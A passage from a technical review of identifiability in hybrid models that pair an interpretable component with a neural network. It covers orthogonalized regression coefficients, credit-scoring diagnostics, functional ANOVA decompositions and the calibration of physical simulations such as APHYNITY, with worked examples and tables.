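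standard error² = Σ (uᵢ − ū)² rᵢ² / (Σ (uᵢ − ū)²)²,

where uᵢ is the patient's age in decades, ū is the average age in the sample, and rᵢ is the residual from the line, not from the complete predictor. We can use this formula because the orthogonalized coefficient is an ordinary regression coefficient. Drawing many new samples from the 100 patients with replacement and repeating the regression on each, a method called the bootstrap, gives about the same answer.

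The smallest standard error, 0.37, is correct if we only want the line closest to the true curve for these 100 patients, because the chance mix of ages in the sample then isn't a source of error. A hospital that wants to apply the slope to next year's patients needs 0.52. The smallest standard error is also the right one for Bradley's δ, which describes one particular map.

All three calculations assume independent patients. If patients on the same ward share a doctor or an infection, their residuals are correlated, and the robust formula has to treat each ward as a unit. Spatial data violate the independence assumption throughout, which is one reason the ordinary intervals did so badly in the Slovenian simulation.

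The formula also requires the coefficient to be the least-squares estimate, which it generally isn't for other kinds of outcome or after early stopping. Rügamer cites Dorigatti and colleagues (2023), who derive valid uncertainty estimates for the interpretable part of a semi-structured network. Bootstrapping the whole procedure, including the network's training, takes more computation but also captures the variation due to the random seed.

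### How much of the predictor do the coefficients describe?

A coefficient can be unique and have an accurate standard error but still describe little of what the predictor does. Medina-Olivares and colleagues therefore call identifiability "only a necessary condition for interpretation". They point out that orthogonality does not guarantee that a linear function has the right form, that the coefficients would be stable in a different population, or that the black-box part is small. In the polynomial examples above, the linear function has the wrong form and its coefficient would change with the population.

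Their credit-risk model, *findr*, comes with three diagnostics. The explained variability ratio is the linear part's share of the variance of the scores. Rügamer had proposed the same ratio for post-hoc orthogonalization. The decision disagreement rate is the share of applicants for whom the linear part and the complete score fall on opposite sides of the cut-off (0 on the log-odds scale). The counterfactual sign error rate measures, for each input, how often a small change that should raise the risk according to the coefficient lowers the complete score instead.

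We can calculate all three for h(x) = x³ − 0.3x, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The linear part, 0.3x, accounts for 57 percent of the variance. Its sign is opposite to that of h when x is between −0.55 and 0.55, so the decisions disagree in 55 percent of cases. The sign error rate is 32 percent. An applicant would learn little from this coefficient, even though the split is unique.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues first tried the diagnostics on simulated data with 10,000 cases and six inputs. When they added curves and interactions to the linear effects, the linear part accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the scores, and its decisions differed from the complete model's in 12 percent of cases. The directions were still reliable, with a sign error rate of at most 4 percent for any input.

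They then fitted the model to eight public credit data sets. The table gives the results without a fairness penalty, averaged over ten random seeds. The first column of numbers shows how much *findr* improved on the AUC of logistic regression.

| Data set | Gain in AUC | Explained variability | Decision disagreement | Highest sign error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 0.008 | 98.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
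| South German | 0.005 | 95.7% | 3.0% | 15.8% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 0.005 | 94.6% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| MyHome | 0.001 | 93.5% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Vehicle Loan | 0.010 | 80.5% | 0.4% | 20.4% |
| UK Credit | 0.010 | 74.9% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Taiwan | 0.052 | 52.7% | 8.4% | 47.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.181 | 39.9% | 3.4% | 21.5% |

In the first four data sets, the coefficients describe nearly the whole model, but the network adds almost nothing there, so a lender could have used logistic regression instead. In the last two, where the network clearly improves the predictions, the coefficients describe at most about half of the variation in the scores. For at least one input in the Taiwanese data, the coefficient predicts the direction of a small change barely better than chance. Medina-Olivares and colleagues conclude that the Taiwanese coefficients remain meaningful but that understanding the model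 also requires examining the network.

The British data show why a single diagnostic is not enough. The linear part never leads to a different decision there, but one of its coefficients has the wrong sign for 43 percent of applicants. The network improves the AUC by only 0.01 on these data, so a lender who has to explain individual scores might prefer to omit it.

The disagreement rate is hard to interpret in the Give Me Some Credit data too, because only 6.7 percent of applicants defaulted. Even a rate of 3.4 percent could cover a large share of the applicants whom either version would reject. A bank should calculate the rate at the cut-off it uses, which may be far below 50 percent.

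The sign error rate has the opposite weakness, since it counts a tiny fall in the score as much as a large one. An input that barely affects the score can easily have a rate near 50 percent. Medina-Olivares and colleagues report only the lowest and highest rates in each data set, so the highest rates may belong to inputs with small coefficients.

With a fairness penalty, a coefficient reflects both how an input relates to default in the data and how strongly the lender chose to equalize the scores. *findr* can penalize differences between the score distributions of younger and older applicants with the same outcome. In the simulation with curves and interactions, where the groups were artificial, a strong penalty raised the highest sign error rate from 4 to 42 percent, while the disagreement rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The penalty most affected the coefficient of the input that differed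 most between the groups.

### Why the coefficient is not a causal effect

The hospital can't conclude from the coefficient alone that raising X by 1 would raise the outcome by 1.8, because two causal stories fit the two-variable example equally well. In the first, X is age and Z is frailty, which rises by 0.8 for each unit of X, and both affect the length of stay. Raising X by 1 then raises the outcome by 1 directly and by 0.8 through Z, for a total of 1.8. In the second, X is the dose of a drug and Z is an earlier illness that raises the dose and also prolongs the stay. Raising the dose by 1 then raises the outcome by only 1, because the illness came earlier and doesn't change.

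The joint distribution of X, Z and Y is the same in both stories, so no method that uses only this distribution can tell the two stories apart, however flexible the black box is. Orthogonalization returns 1.8 in either case.

This matters because the coefficient of X can include the effects of other variables even when the network receives a complete patient record. Before orthogonalization, if the split is unique, the network in a sense controls for everything in the record. Orthogonalization undoes this by attributing to X the part of those variables' effects that X predicts linearly. In the drug example, the network uses the data on the illness, but the coefficient of the dose still includes the harm done by the illness.

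Partialling out gives the answer for the second story only if the record contains everything that affects both the dose and the stay. In spatial data, researchers sometimes hope that location can stand in for unmeasured variables. *Two-stage estimators for spatial confounding with point-referenced data* partials out a smooth function of location from both the exposure and the outcome. The method did well in simulations with severe confounding, and the paper applies it to industrial chemicals and a thyroid-related hormone in blood.

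The hope is justified only for some exposures. *The Importance of Scale for Spatial-Confounding Bias and Precision of Spatial Regression* (Paciorek, 2010) shows that a spatial effect can reduce the bias only if the exposure varies over shorter distances than the unmeasured confounder. If air pollution differs from street to street and diet only from region to region, we can compare streets within a region. If both differ only between regions, removing the regional pattern leaves no differences in pollution to compare, much as partialling out fails when Z determines X. In Paciorek's study of black carbon pollution and birth weight, controlling for large-scale spatial variation appeared to reduce the bias but made the estimated effect less certain.

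Khan and Calder restrict their conclusions to linear associations and observe that the literature on spatial confounding often blurs the difference between association and cause. The coefficient can mislead even when the model is causal and exact. Suppose h(x) = x³ − 0.3x gave the true effect of a drug at every dose, with x as the dose relative to the average. The coefficient of +0.3 would have the wrong sign for a patient on the average dose, for whom a small increase in dose would lower h.

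## What if the interpretable part is a set of curves, one for each feature?

A straight line describes x³ − 0.3x badly because the function bends. If the interpretable part can be any curve in x, it reproduces this function exactly and leaves nothing for the black box. With several features, we can give each its own curve:

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d),

where f₀ is a constant. We can read such an additive model by looking at d graphs. The black-box part then only has to supply the interactions, which are effects of one feature that depend on the values of others. But the split is not unique until we say exactly what counts as an interaction.

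### Independent features

The functional ANOVA decomposition writes a predictor as a constant, a curve for each feature, a term for each pair of features, a term for each triple, and so on:

h(x) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Wassily Hoeffding introduced this decomposition in 1948 for independent inputs, and Ilya Sobol later used it to measure how much each input contributes to the variation in a model's output. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, state that it is unique when every term averages zero over each of its own features while the others stay fixed.

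This condition is enough because averaging both sides over every feature except x₁ removes every term that contains another feature, leaving h₀ + h₁(x₁). So the curve for x₁ is the average prediction among cases with that value of x₁, minus the overall average. The pair terms follow in the same way, after subtracting the curves. The condition also makes the terms orthogonal, so their variances add up to the variance of h. A Sobol index is one term's share of that variance.

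For example, suppose a patient stays one day longer if they take both of two drugs, A and B, but neither drug has any effect alone. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for patients who take A and B, and 0 otherwise, so that h = x₁x₂. If a share p of patients takes each drug, independently of the other, then

x₁x₂ = p² + p(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − p) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p).

The slope for each drug is p. The two curves together account for a share 2p/(1 + p) of the variance.

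| Share of patients taking each drug | Slope for each drug (days) | Variance explained by the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 95% |

Like the linear coefficients in the last section, the slopes depend on the input distribution. Adding A lengthens the stay by one day for patients on B and has no effect on everyone else, and the slope for A is the average of these effects over all patients. At p = 0.9, the graphs make each drug appear to add nearly a day, and the black-box part looks negligible. A doctor who relied on the graphs would expect a patient on neither drug to stay 0.9 days longer after starting A, but A alone has no effect.

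### Interactions that absorb curves

Software that fits curves and interactions together does not impose this condition by default. Schmid (2026) gives the example x₁ + x₁x₂ in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, where any part of x₁ can be moved into the pair term. Märtens and Yau (2020) prove in *Neural Decomposition* that neural networks always have this problem. If a two-input network's first-layer weights for one input are zero, its output does not depend on that input, so every curve is also a possible pair term, and c = 1.

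Märtens and Yau make the split unique during training by requiring each network's integral over each of its inputs to be zero. A fixed penalty on violations did not enforce this in their test, so they added a multiplier that training adjusts.

We can also repair the split after training. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, do this for models made of trees, whose pair terms are tables of numbers. Their procedure, purification, works as follows for one table:

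1. Subtract from each row its average, weighted by how often each cell occurs, and add that average to the curve for the row's feature.
2. Do the same with the columns.
3. Repeat both steps until every row and column averages zero.
4. Subtract each curve's average from the curve and add it to the constant.

Models with larger interactions start from the highest order and work down. The predictions never change.

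Suppose a set of trees has put the whole effect of the two drugs into the pair table, and half the patients take each drug.

| Patient takes | Pair term at first | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| A only | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Step 1 gives the curve for A a slope of half a day, and step 2 does the same for B. If the extra day instead occurred whenever a patient took at least one of the drugs, both slopes would still be half a day, and the pure interaction would be the last column with its signs reversed.

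Purification is a form of backfitting. One pass is enough when the features are independent, but convergence slows as they become more dependent. Lengerich and colleagues state a theorem that the amount left to move at least halves at every step, but this is false for strongly dependent features. With two binary features that each equal 1 half the time and have a correlation of 0.9, each step after the first can leave 90 percent of what remained. In their tests, nearly everything moved in the first pass, but they used random weights, which probably produced little dependence.

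On real data, purification changed some interpretations completely. In a model of California house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. In models of reoffending among defendants in Florida, many curves learned directly by boosted trees had the opposite sign from those in other additive models, and purifying the trees brought their curves much closer to those of the other models. A method called GA2M fits the curves before the interactions, which left less for purification to move. Purification still noticeably changed GA2M's curve for blood urea nitrogen in a model of deaths in intensive care, because that feature took part in many interactions. Purification would also remove the arbitrariness in the interpretable shares that Wang and colleagues report for PIE.

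Lengerich and colleagues also reinterpret a simulation study by Wright, Ziegler and König, which seemed to show that random forests are poor at learning interactions. One setting used x₁x₂ and another used x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. If each feature is present in half of the cases, the pure interaction is the same in both settings, but each feature's slope is 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. The forests did better in the second setting, which suggests that they find an interaction more easily when its features also have strong individual effects.

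Whether two features interact can depend on the scale of the outcome. The product of two positive features, x₁x₂, contains an interaction, but its logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂, the sum of two curves. A hospital could therefore find a large black-box part when it models length of stay and none when it models the logarithm of length of stay.

### Dependent features

The formulas for independent features fail when features are related. Suppose again that h = X + Z, where X and Z have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The average of h is 1.8X among cases with the same X, and 1.8Z among cases with the same Z. Subtracting both from h leaves a supposed interaction of −0.8X − 0.8Z, which is the sum of two more straight lines. The variances of the three terms are 90, 90 and 64 percent of the variance of h, a total of 244 percent.

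Building on work by Charles Stone, Giles Hooker proposed a different condition in 2007, called hierarchical orthogonality. Each term must be orthogonal to every function that uses only some of that term's features. For example, a pair term in x₁ and x₂ must be orthogonal to every curve in x₁ and every curve in x₂, but need not be orthogonal to a curve in x₃. For X + Z, this condition gives the curves X and Z and no interaction.

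Suppose 90 percent of patients still take each of the two drugs, but doctors usually prescribe them together. The pair term must average zero in every row and column of the table. So if we multiply its value in each cell by the share of patients there, the four products must have the same size and alternating signs. The size of the value is therefore inversely proportional to the share.

| Patient takes | Share, independent drugs | Pure interaction | Share, drugs prescribed together | Pure interaction |
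|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 0.81 | 8% | 0.11 |
| A only | 9% | −0.09 | 2% | −0.44 |
| B only | 9% | −0.09 | 2% | −0.44 |
| Both | 81% | 0.01 | 88% | 0.01 |

The slope for each drug falls from 0.9 to 0.55 days. Partialling out produces the same slope because it gives little weight to patients who take B, nearly all of whom also take A.

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) extends the division by shares to any number of categorical features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) does the same for continuous features by dividing polynomials by the density of the inputs. The terms are then weighted sums of known functions, and we can estimate the weights by least squares. TreeHFD estimates the terms from sets of trees. But *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still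 describes the computation for dependent inputs as a difficult and open problem.

Chastaing and colleagues prove that a hierarchically orthogonal decomposition exists and is unique if the input distribution meets a condition. However the features are divided into two groups, every combination of values must be at least some fixed fraction as common as it would be if the groups were independent. The condition fails when values that occur separately can never occur together. Age and years of illness fail it, for example, because nobody can have been ill for longer than they have lived.

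Il Idrissi and colleagues allow such cases. They require that two groups of features share no information beyond the features they have in common, so no feature can be an exact function of the others. They also limit how strongly the groups can be correlated, as measured by the Friedrichs angles between them. If all possible combinations of age and years of illness are equally common, the highest correlation between a function of one and a function of the other is 0.5, and both requirements hold.

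Il Idrissi and colleagues call these conditions very mild, but the second becomes strict as features are added. It requires a matrix to be positive definite, where the matrix has ones on the diagonal and the negated cosines of the angles elsewhere. With three features, if the cosines were equal for all pairs of groups in which neither contains the other, they would have to be below 1/3. The condition is sufficient, so a unique decomposition may still exist when it fails. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice, and that another choice could give a different unique decomposition.

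### Variances that no longer add up

When features are dependent, their curves can be correlated. The variance of X + Z is 3.6, of which each curve contributes 1 and their covariance contributes 1.6. Chastaing and colleagues assign each term its own variance plus its covariances with the other terms. X and Z then each get 50 percent of the variance, with 28 percent from the feature's own variance and 22 percent from the covariance.

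These shares always add up to 100 percent, but they can't be read as proportions because some can be negative. For X − 0.5Z, the same rule gives X a share of 133 percent and Z a share of −33 percent. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore report the two ingredients separately, as "structural" and "correlative" contributions.

Dependence between features also changes what counts as an interaction, and Chastaing and colleagues overlook this in their example, X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂. They treat the product, minus its average, as the pure interaction. But when the features are correlated, the product is correlated with X₁², so part of it belongs in the curves. If both features are standard normal with a correlation of ρ, hierarchical orthogonality moves ρ(x² − 1)/(1 + ρ²) into each curve. The product is a pure interaction at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.8 the curves account for 95 percent of the product's variance.

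With three or more features, the interpretable part as a whole can be correlated with the black-box part. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 equally often, while x₃ equals x₁x₂ in 90 percent of cases and −x₁x₂ in the rest. The predictor h = x₁x₂ does not use x₃. Hierarchical orthogonality makes all three curves zero, because x₁x₂ is orthogonal to every function of x₁ or x₂ alone. Yet a curve in x₃ could explain 64 percent of the variance of h.

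### Giving the curves as much as possible

*Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Kohler, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) uses a different condition, stacked orthogonality, which compares whole levels. The curves are level 1, the pair terms are level 2, and so on. The sum of the terms at each level must be uncorrelated with the sum of all lower-level terms. The variances of the levels then add up, but those of single curves may not. Schmid, a co-author, defines the degree of interpretability as the share of the variance in levels 1 and 2 together.

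As Schmid writes this condition, it is too weak to make the split unique. For x₁ + x₁x₂, with x₁ and x₂ as independent features that are 1 or −1 equally often, it allows the curves 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂ with a remainder of 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + x₁x₂. The algorithm imposes a stronger condition:

1. Compute the black box's predictions for a sample of cases.
2. Fit a neural additive model, with a small network for each feature and each combination of features, to those predictions.
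3. Starting at the highest level, project the sum of that level's terms onto the space spanned by the lower levels, and move the projection down.

Step 3 extends Rügamer's post-hoc orthogonalization. The step makes each level orthogonal to everything the lower levels' networks can express, which rules out the curves 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂ above. Overfitting is harmless in step 2 because the aim is to copy the predictions exactly, and they contain no noise. When there are many features, the analyst chooses the effects of interest and puts everything else into one final term.

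Kohler and colleagues applied the method to a random forest that predicts the biological condition of streams around Chesapeake Bay on a scale from 0 to 100. The curves for features such as forest cover and precipitation accounted for 90.8 percent of the variance in the model's predictions, which is enough for them to serve as a fair summary of the model. Their accuracy as a description of the streams depends on how well the model predicts.

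Maximum Interpretation Decomposition pursues the same aim directly. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, describe a software package that minimizes the "uninterpreted variation ratio",

E[(h(X) − h_m(X))²] / Var(h(X)),

where h_m is the sum of all terms with at most m features. Within h_m, each term must also satisfy hierarchical orthogonality. With m = 1, the result is the projection of h onto sums of curves, as under stacked orthogonality. With m = 2, the curves can change. The table compares the rules for the predictor x₁x₂, which does not use x₃.

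| Rule | Curve for x₃ | Variance explained by the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical orthogonality | 0 | 0% |
| Stacked orthogonality | 0.8x₃ | 64% |
| Maximum Interpretation, curves only | 0.8x₃ | 64% |
| Maximum Interpretation, curves and pairs | 0 | 0% |

An auditor who wants to know which features a predictor uses needs the first rule, which always gives an unused feature a curve of zero. Someone who can show only one graph per feature and wants the graphs to match the predictions as closely as possible needs the second or third rule. But under those rules, the graph for x₃ does not imply that changing x₃ would change the prediction.

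Maximum Interpretation Decomposition always exists but is not always unique. If several solutions fit equally well, Asashiba and colleagues choose the one whose terms have the smallest total mean square. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are identical in the data and the predictor is 2x₁, this rule gives both curves a slope of 1, although the predictor does not use x₂.

Ferrere and colleagues used hierarchical orthogonality to decompose boosted trees and neural networks trained on six public data sets. Together, curves and pairs reproduced between 85 and 99 percent of the variance of the predictions. The curves alone reproduced 91 percent for boosted trees that predict income from census data, and 86 percent for trees that use 81 features to predict the temperature at which materials become superconducting. Ferrere and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept, and they have no theory yet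 of how accurate the estimated terms are.

### Averaging over combinations that never occur

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, make the decomposition unique with a different condition. Averaging the predictor over any group of features must give the same result as deleting every term that contains any of those features. The curve for x₁ is then the partial-dependence curve that Claes and colleagues used (the average prediction when every record gets the same x₁), minus the overall average.

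The rule of Hiabu and colleagues and hierarchical orthogonality can give the same feature curves of different shapes. Suppose h = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. The rule of Hiabu and colleagues gives x₁ the curve x₁ − 0.6, a straight line with slope 1 at any correlation. If the features are normal, hierarchical orthogonality gives about x₁ + 0.55(x₁² − 1), which bends upwards because x₁ and x₂ tend to be high together and low together.

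Hiabu and colleagues use this example to criticize SHAP values, a popular way of dividing a single prediction among the features. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the SHAP value of x₁ is exactly 0, so x₁ appears not to matter. In their decomposition, the curve for x₁ contributes 0.4 and half of the interaction contributes −0.4, so the two cancel.

Their rule also makes it easy to remove a protected feature such as gender. Deleting every term that contains the feature is the same as averaging the predictor over it. Under Hiabu and colleagues' causal assumptions, this also removes the feature's indirect influence through the other features.

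However, the curves depend on the predictor's values at combinations that may never occur, such as a patient aged 30 with 40 years of illness. Hiabu and colleagues point out that two predictors can agree wherever there are data and still get different SHAP values, and the same is true of their curves. The rule gives one set of curves for each fully specified predictor, but the data distribution does not determine that set, so the curves are not identifiable in the sense used here. Hierarchical and stacked orthogonality avoid this problem because they use only averages over the actual input distribution.

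### Unique curves can still mislead

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue that a unique set of curves may still explain the data poorly. In one of their examples, the outcome depends on three of seven features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, and X₅ is almost exactly the square of a fourth feature, X₃. A neural additive model with the three correct features had a test error of 0.528. When X₃ replaced X₅, the error was 0.539. Noise alone would give an error of 0.5. An analyst who tried only the second set of features would report a clear curve for X₃, which has no direct effect on the outcome.

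This example is about choosing features, and a large enough sample would favor the correct set. With real data, however, the analyst does not know which set is correct and can easily ignore a difference of 0.01. Zhang, Martinelli and John therefore recommend showing experts several models that predict about equally well and letting them choose the features.

They also tested a penalty on correlation between the curves, which its inventors had proposed to make additive models easier to interpret. The predictor was min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, and the features had a correlation of 0.9. A stronger penalty made the curves less correlated, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly, so it remained hard to say what each feature contributed.

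Zhang, Martinelli and John describe this predictor as having individual effects −0.1x₁ and −0.1x₂, which slope downwards, and an interaction min(x₁, x₂). Functional ANOVA moves part of the minimum into the curves. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so the curves gain 0.5x₁ and 0.5x₂, and each has an overall slope of +0.4. Both descriptions fit the same predictor exactly, so a reader cannot interpret the sign of either slope without knowing which definition of an interaction the analyst used.

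## What if the interpretable part is a physical model?

The parameters of a physical model usually have true values, whereas a regression slope can be a useful summary even if nothing in the world corresponds to it. If the interpretable part is the equation of a falling ball, its parameter g is the acceleration due to gravity, and an estimate of 6 m/s² is wrong however well the whole predictor fits. A rule for choosing a split therefore has to pick out a single split, and that split has to have the right parameters.

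### Calibration

Engineers often have a computer simulation with some unknown parameters, and adjust these until the output fits the observations. This is called calibration. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), allowed for the fact that simulations simplify reality. Leaving out a scale factor, their model is

y = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

The simulation f, with parameters θ, is the interpretable part. The black-box part δ, called the model discrepancy, is the error that remains even when the simulation uses the right parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as a random function drawn from a Gaussian process with an average of zero.

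*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with a simple machine that turns effort x into work. Without friction, the work would be βx, where the true efficiency β is 0.65. Friction reduces the work to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). If we ignore the friction and fit a line through the origin, we get the following estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Range of effort | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited data |
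|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

More data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong value. In the middle row, which has 91 observations, the true efficiency is more than six standard deviations from the estimate.

Adding a Gaussian-process discrepancy, δ, helps with only some of these problems. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more observations. The range of plausible values for β becomes much wider, which is more realistic, but it still excludes 0.65 and does not shrink with more data. O'Hagan points out that this happens because δ can make up for any error in β. Predictions beyond the data remain unreliable because no observations constrain δ there.

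Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, recovered the true value only when they made realistic assumptions about the discrepancy δ. For the machine, O'Hagan assumes that δ and its slope are both zero at x = 0, and that δ is falling at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. An engineer could justify this by arguing that friction losses are negligible at low effort and grow as effort increases.

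These assumptions make β the slope of the true curve at the origin, so the split is unique. But this is the same kind of split as the earlier one with polynomials that begin at x², where c = 1 and the coefficient was unstable. The precision of the estimate therefore depends in large part on the assumption that δ is smooth.

### Defining the parameter by the best fit

Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, respond to the ambiguity by redefining the parameter as the value that minimizes the mean squared distance between the simulation and the true process. This value is identifiable if only one θ reaches the minimum.

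They also show that, with noiseless data and a fixed kernel, a simplified version of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method converges to the parameter that minimizes a different measure of the discrepancy, one that penalizes wiggles heavily. Their example compares three simulations. One has a large, smooth error with a root mean square of about 3.2, and another has the error sin(2πx), with a root mean square of 0.7. The wiggly error is smaller at every point, but the method scores it at 17,979 and the smooth error at 12.6. Lower scores are better, so the method picks the simulation with the larger errors.

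This is a serious defect if the simulation has to make predictions on its own. It matters less if the goal is to estimate a physical constant, because the effect of missing friction may well be large and smooth.

Tuo and Wu's definition has the opposite weakness because it can make a biased value the target. For the simple machine, with efforts spread evenly from 0.1 to 4, the best-fitting efficiency is 0.565, the biased value in the table. Like any projection, the best-fitting value changes with the input distribution. Li and Xiong (2026) warn in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* that the best-fitting parameter need not be the true physical one if the simulation is imperfect.

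Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models*, keeps the Gaussian process but requires the discrepancy to be orthogonal to the derivative of the simulation with respect to each parameter. The projected kernels described earlier impose the same kind of condition. It is closely related to Tuo and Wu's definition. At the best fit, a small change in a parameter does not reduce the squared distance, which means that

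E[(h(X) − f(X, θ)) ∂f(X, θ)/∂θ] = 0,

where h is the true process.

Plumlee's example is a ball that starts at height 8 with a downward speed of 1. Gravity is 10 and the drag coefficient is 0.2. The simulation leaves out drag and computes the height at time x as 8 + v₀x − (g/2)x². No choice of v₀ and g reproduces the true path exactly.

The discrepancy must be orthogonal to x and x². If we weight all times in the first second equally, only v₀ ≈ −1.6 and g ≈ 5.9 satisfy this condition. With these values, the simulated ball stays within about 0.1 of the true height throughout. The split is therefore unique and the fit is good, but the estimated gravity is 41 percent too weak because drag affects the height much as weaker gravity would.

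### Knowing where the physics is right

To get the true value, an analyst needs some knowledge of the discrepancy beyond what the data provide. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) introduces the discrepancy decomposition, a method that requires a modest amount of such knowledge. Li and Xiong have the analyst choose one region of the inputs for each unknown parameter and specify the average discrepancy there at the true parameter values, with zero as the default.

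For the simple machine, this means choosing β so that βx and the true work have the same average over the region. If the region is all efforts from 0 to 4, β is 0.575. If it is only efforts below 0.5, where friction hardly matters, β is 0.639. Each region gives a unique β, and an engineer who knows where the losses are small will prefer 0.639.

The original method treats the effect of a wrong parameter as linear. Li and Xiong add a term for the nonlinear remainder and constrain it so that the parameters stay identifiable. They applied their version to mirrors used in chip-making machines and predicted the mirrors' behavior at temperatures far above those in the data much more accurately than existing calibration methods did. The true parameters matter for this kind of task because there are no data at those temperatures to fit a flexible correction.

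### The smallest correction

*Sobolev Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models* (2024) describes Tuo and Wu's approach as defining the parameter in a "discrepancy-minimal way". Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, apply a similar idea to equations of motion. Their method is called APHYNITY. The state X of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, changes at a rate

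dX/dt = F_p(X) + F_a(X),

where F_p is the physical model and F_a is a neural network. Without further conditions, the network could produce all of the motion. APHYNITY therefore chooses the split with the smallest F_a, in mean square over the observed states, among all splits that reproduce the data.

The two parts must add up to the true rate F at every observed state, so F_a equals F − F_p. Making F_a as small as possible therefore means finding the physical model nearest to F. The split exists and is unique if every function has exactly one nearest physical model. Under mean squared distance, this holds if the set of physical models is closed and convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Otherwise, it can fail. For example, if theory allowed only the values 1 and 3 for a coefficient and the best fit were 2, both models would be equally near.

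In practice, Yin and colleagues minimize the size of the network's output plus a weighted error in the predicted trajectories. They keep raising the weight on the error during training so that the penalty on the network's output determines the split without spoiling the fit.

They tested the method on simulated systems with known parameters: a chemical reaction with diffusion, a damped wave and a damped pendulum. The incomplete physical models leave out the reactions, the wave's damping and the pendulum's friction. The table gives the errors in the physical parameters. "Network added freely" means that the physical model and the network were trained jointly, with no control over the split.

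| System | Physical model | Physical model alone | Network added freely | APHYNITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion | Incomplete | 67.6% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Reaction–diffusion | Complete | 0.17% | 25.4% | 0.10% |
| Wave | Incomplete | 10.4% | 0.51% | 0.31% |
| Wave | Complete | 1.38% | 0.71% | 0.70% |
| Pendulum | Incomplete | 13.2% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Pendulum | Complete | 0.45% | 4.65% | 0.39% |

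(For naive training on the incomplete reaction–diffusion model, Yin and colleagues give 6.39 percent in their main text and 8.4 percent in the detailed results.)

When the physical model is incomplete, most of the improvement comes from simply adding a network. For the pendulum, controlling the split reduces the error only from 4.5 to 4.0 percent. Control matters more when the physical model is complete. An unconstrained network then fits effects that the equation could have explained, and the error for reaction–diffusion rises from 0.17 to 25.4 percent. APHYNITY avoids this by choosing the smallest correction, which is zero when the equation is correct.

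The task is harder when the parameters differ from one recording to the next. For reaction–diffusion in this setting, APHYNITY's errors in the two diffusion coefficients were 11.8 and 18.7 percent, compared with about 55 percent for the physical model alone.

Fitting the pendulum equation alone also minimizes a discrepancy, but in the pendulum's position rather than its acceleration. This is essentially Tuo and Wu's rule, and it gives an error of 13.2 percent instead of 4.0 percent. Which discrepancy is "smallest" therefore depends on which quantity is measured.

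### Is the smallest correction the true one?

APHYNITY returns the true parameters only if the missing physics is orthogonal to what the physical model can express. For the pendulum we can check this. Let φ be the angle and φ′ its speed. The true acceleration is

φ″ = −ω² sin φ − αφ′,

where ω² measures the strength of gravity and α the friction. The physical model contains only −a sin φ, so the network has to supply (a − ω²) sin φ − αφ′. The mean square of this correction along a trajectory is smallest when

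a = ω² + α ∫ sin φ · φ′ dt / ∫ sin² φ dt.

Since sin φ · φ′ is the derivative of −cos φ, the upper integral is the cosine of the starting angle minus the cosine of the final angle, so it never exceeds 2, however long we observe the pendulum. The lower integral keeps growing as long as the pendulum swings. Over many swings, friction is therefore nearly orthogonal to gravity, and a is close to ω². This happens because gravity pulls the same way at a given angle whether the pendulum is rising or falling, while friction reverses direction.

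But friction also makes the swings die out, and then the lower integral stops growing. For small swings that start from rest and continue until they die out, the formula becomes

a = ω⁴/(ω² + α²).

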